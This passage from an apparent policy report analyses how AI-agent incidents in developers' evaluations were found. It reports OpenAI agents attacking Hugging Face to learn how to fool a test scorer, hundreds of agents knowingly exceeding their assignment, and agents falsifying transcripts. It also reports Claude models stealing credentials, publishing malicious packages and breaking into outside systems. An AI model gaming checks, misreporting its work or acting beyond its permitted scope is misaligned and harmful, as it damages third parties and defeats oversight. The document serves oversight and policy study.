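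An embedded evaluator who could read the on-call staff's discussion on June 27 would have had a better chance than either. The evaluator would only have needed to ask why a test should continue after agents had used it to attack the company's own network.

### What METR and Redwood Research added

METR and Redwood Research published their outside investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe three visits to OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They had planned a single two-day visit.

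The extra visits improved the evidence. At first, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received the messages from the agents' main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model that had done most of the hacking, which OpenAI had locked away.

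The investigation revealed much more about the agents. OpenAI's report says they went to Hugging Face because it might hold material relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be completed as intended, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment.

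The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The investigation added little about the company. Its official period began on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read date from July 7 or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the whole period as July 7 to 13. Checking OpenAI's report was also outside their scope, so the three internal warnings in the table above are known only from OpenAI's own account. The company deserves credit for publishing embarrassing dates, but no outsider has established who made the decision on June 27 or what they knew.

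OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the text notes wherever OpenAI removed anything important to their conclusions. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and took no other payment. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have this worry, which is much like the worry a factory's auditor in Gujarat had about losing a client.

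METR says that a fuller investigation would trace the behavior back to the model's training and check whether the planned fixes deal with the cause, and that it could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Anthropic's search through old tests

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 past runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By July 24, staff had found all three incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

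In one of the three incidents, Claude took login details from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. In the third, it broke into a company's online application. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

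This case is almost identical to the example of the badly isolated test machines. It also shows how long an open path can go unnoticed when nobody checks. The first break-in took place in April, and Anthropic's transcripts contained the evidence from that day on. The company found it within two days when it searched in July, so the search was evidently not too difficult to do earlier. The same search, run monthly, would have found the break-in within about a month instead of roughly three.

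Neither of the two victim organizations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusions. The public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but its operators had no way of knowing that an AI company's test had produced it.

A small random sample would probably have missed the three incidents, which involved six runs out of 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The EU code requires at least five samples for each evaluation, and someone who read only five runs would have had about a 0.02% chance. Anthropic found the incidents because it searched specifically for signs of internet access.

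An audit could have exposed this practice more easily than required documents or informal contact. An auditor who tried to reach the internet from the test machines would have succeeded within minutes. But the machines were in Irregular's environment, so an audit that covered only Anthropic's systems would have missed them. Laws that require audits should extend them to the contractors that run a developer's tests.

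Anthropic's post does not mention a regulator, and the first official word of the incidents seems to have been the private briefing to the Commission. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing incidents that the victims had not noticed. But both Anthropic and OpenAI looked for such incidents only after a hacked company's announcement gave them a reason to. Their searches found at least four more break-ins, including the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered.

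A regulator could make this routine. Whenever a developer discloses an incident, officials could ask every other developer to search its records for the same kind of event and report the result within two weeks. The Commission can already make such a request under Article 91. Judging by Anthropic's search, which took two days, this would take a developer little time.

One search is not enough, though. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its July search had not found. Either the incident happened after the runs that the company reviewed in July, or the search did not cover it, or the company overlooked it.

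### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Five incidents are too few to show who usually discovers wrongdoing. Research on corporate fraud covers many more cases, and in those, auditors and regulators also played a modest role in discovering the fraud.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They credited employees with 17% of detections, and the media and industry regulators (such as those for energy or aviation) with 13% each. Auditors accounted for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job includes policing fraud, for 7%.

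The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases from around the world, most of them thefts or other frauds by people against their own employers. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, internal auditors 14% and external auditors 3%. Employees supplied just over half of the tips, so their tips uncovered about 22% of all cases, roughly seven times the external auditors' share.

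Someone who commits fraud knows about it, and colleagues often suspect it. By contrast, nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the test machines were open to the internet, so no employee could have reported it. Several people must have known about the decision to continue OpenAI's test on June 27, so an employee could have reported that. The fraud figures are therefore a better guide to practices that staff recognize as bad, such as ignoring alerts, than to mistakes that everyone has overlooked.

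The comparison is also unfair to auditors of AI companies. Every large listed company has an annual financial audit, so auditors had a chance to find nearly all the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. No law required an audit of a frontier developer in 2026, and hardly anyone was carrying them out, so the fact that audits found none of the incidents is weak evidence about how well audits work.

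Financial auditors may also prevent frauds that never enter the statistics. A bookkeeper who expects an auditor to compare the accounts with the bank statements may decide not to steal. That effect could be large, but neither study can measure it.

Dyck and colleagues also found that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards are rarely available. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

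### Channels open to staff

Staff at AI companies have two main official reporting channels, and neither pays a reward. The AI Office opened an online whistleblowing tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language and answer officials' questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names.

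Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and current and former employees. But the rules work through the national laws of EU countries, so they would probably not stop a company in San Francisco from firing an engineer there. Anonymity is a more useful protection for most employees of frontier developers.

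California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company who can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Employees who win a retaliation suit can recover their legal fees. Large developers must tell their directors every quarter what staff have reported through the internal channel.

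SB 53 sets a high threshold for protecting employees who report an unsafe practice. An engineer who saw agents on the internet in May would have had trouble arguing that this posed a specific danger of mass casualties. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company had promised in its published framework to isolate its test machines, because breaking that promise would violate SB 53. General California law also protects employees who report violations of other laws, such as those against hacking. Few engineers will want to work this out on their own before they speak up, so a simple rule protecting any good-faith report about agents leaving their test environment would probably bring in more warnings.

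There is little evidence that staff at AI developers have reported unsafe practices to officials. The published accounts of the RubyGems, Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents do not mention a tip to officials, though one might have been kept confidential. California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized summary of employee reports every year, starting on January 1, 2027. The first summary should show whether anyone has come forward in the state.

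Some staff have preferred to speak publicly. Bueno Rebolledo and colleagues mention two Anthropic researchers who warned that rapid progress in AI could lead to human extinction. Such warnings may influence legislators, but an official cannot learn from them which machine to check. Staff who know of a specific bad practice have more to fear from speaking, because few colleagues know about it and the company can guess who talked. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October is unlikely to have eased that fear.

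### The incidents missing from the table

The table makes every preventive route look worse than it is, because it includes only incidents that happened, were found and became public. It leaves out break-ins that an auditor or an internal reviewer prevented by closing an open path in time. If an outside tester had persuaded Irregular to check its network settings in March, Anthropic's three incidents would not be in the table, and nobody would have counted this as a success for audits.

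Incidents that nobody has found are also missing, and there may be many. Services Australia and the two organizations that Anthropic reached did not notice that an agent had been in their systems. They learned of it only because the developers searched their own records and told them. If a developer never searches, a quiet intrusion like these may never be discovered. The two incidents that victims did notice were unusually easy to spot, with a flood of packages in one case and hundreds of agents in the other.

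This also makes the lags in the table too short, because averages based only on discovered incidents leave out the longest delays. An agent may have entered another company's system in April without anyone knowing about it yet, and the lag for that incident would still be growing.

The table is also not a fair ranking of developers. OpenAI appears three times, but it has searched billions of runs, and the researchers at Nightingale have looked closely at its agents. A company with no recorded incidents may isolate its machines better, or it may not have looked for incidents. Regulators could start to tell the difference by asking each developer how many incidents it has found, how many runs it has searched, over what period and for what signs. Officials should be more worried by a company that reports no incidents but can't say how many runs it searched than by one that reports three and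 can. Anthropic has voluntarily published the number of runs it searched.
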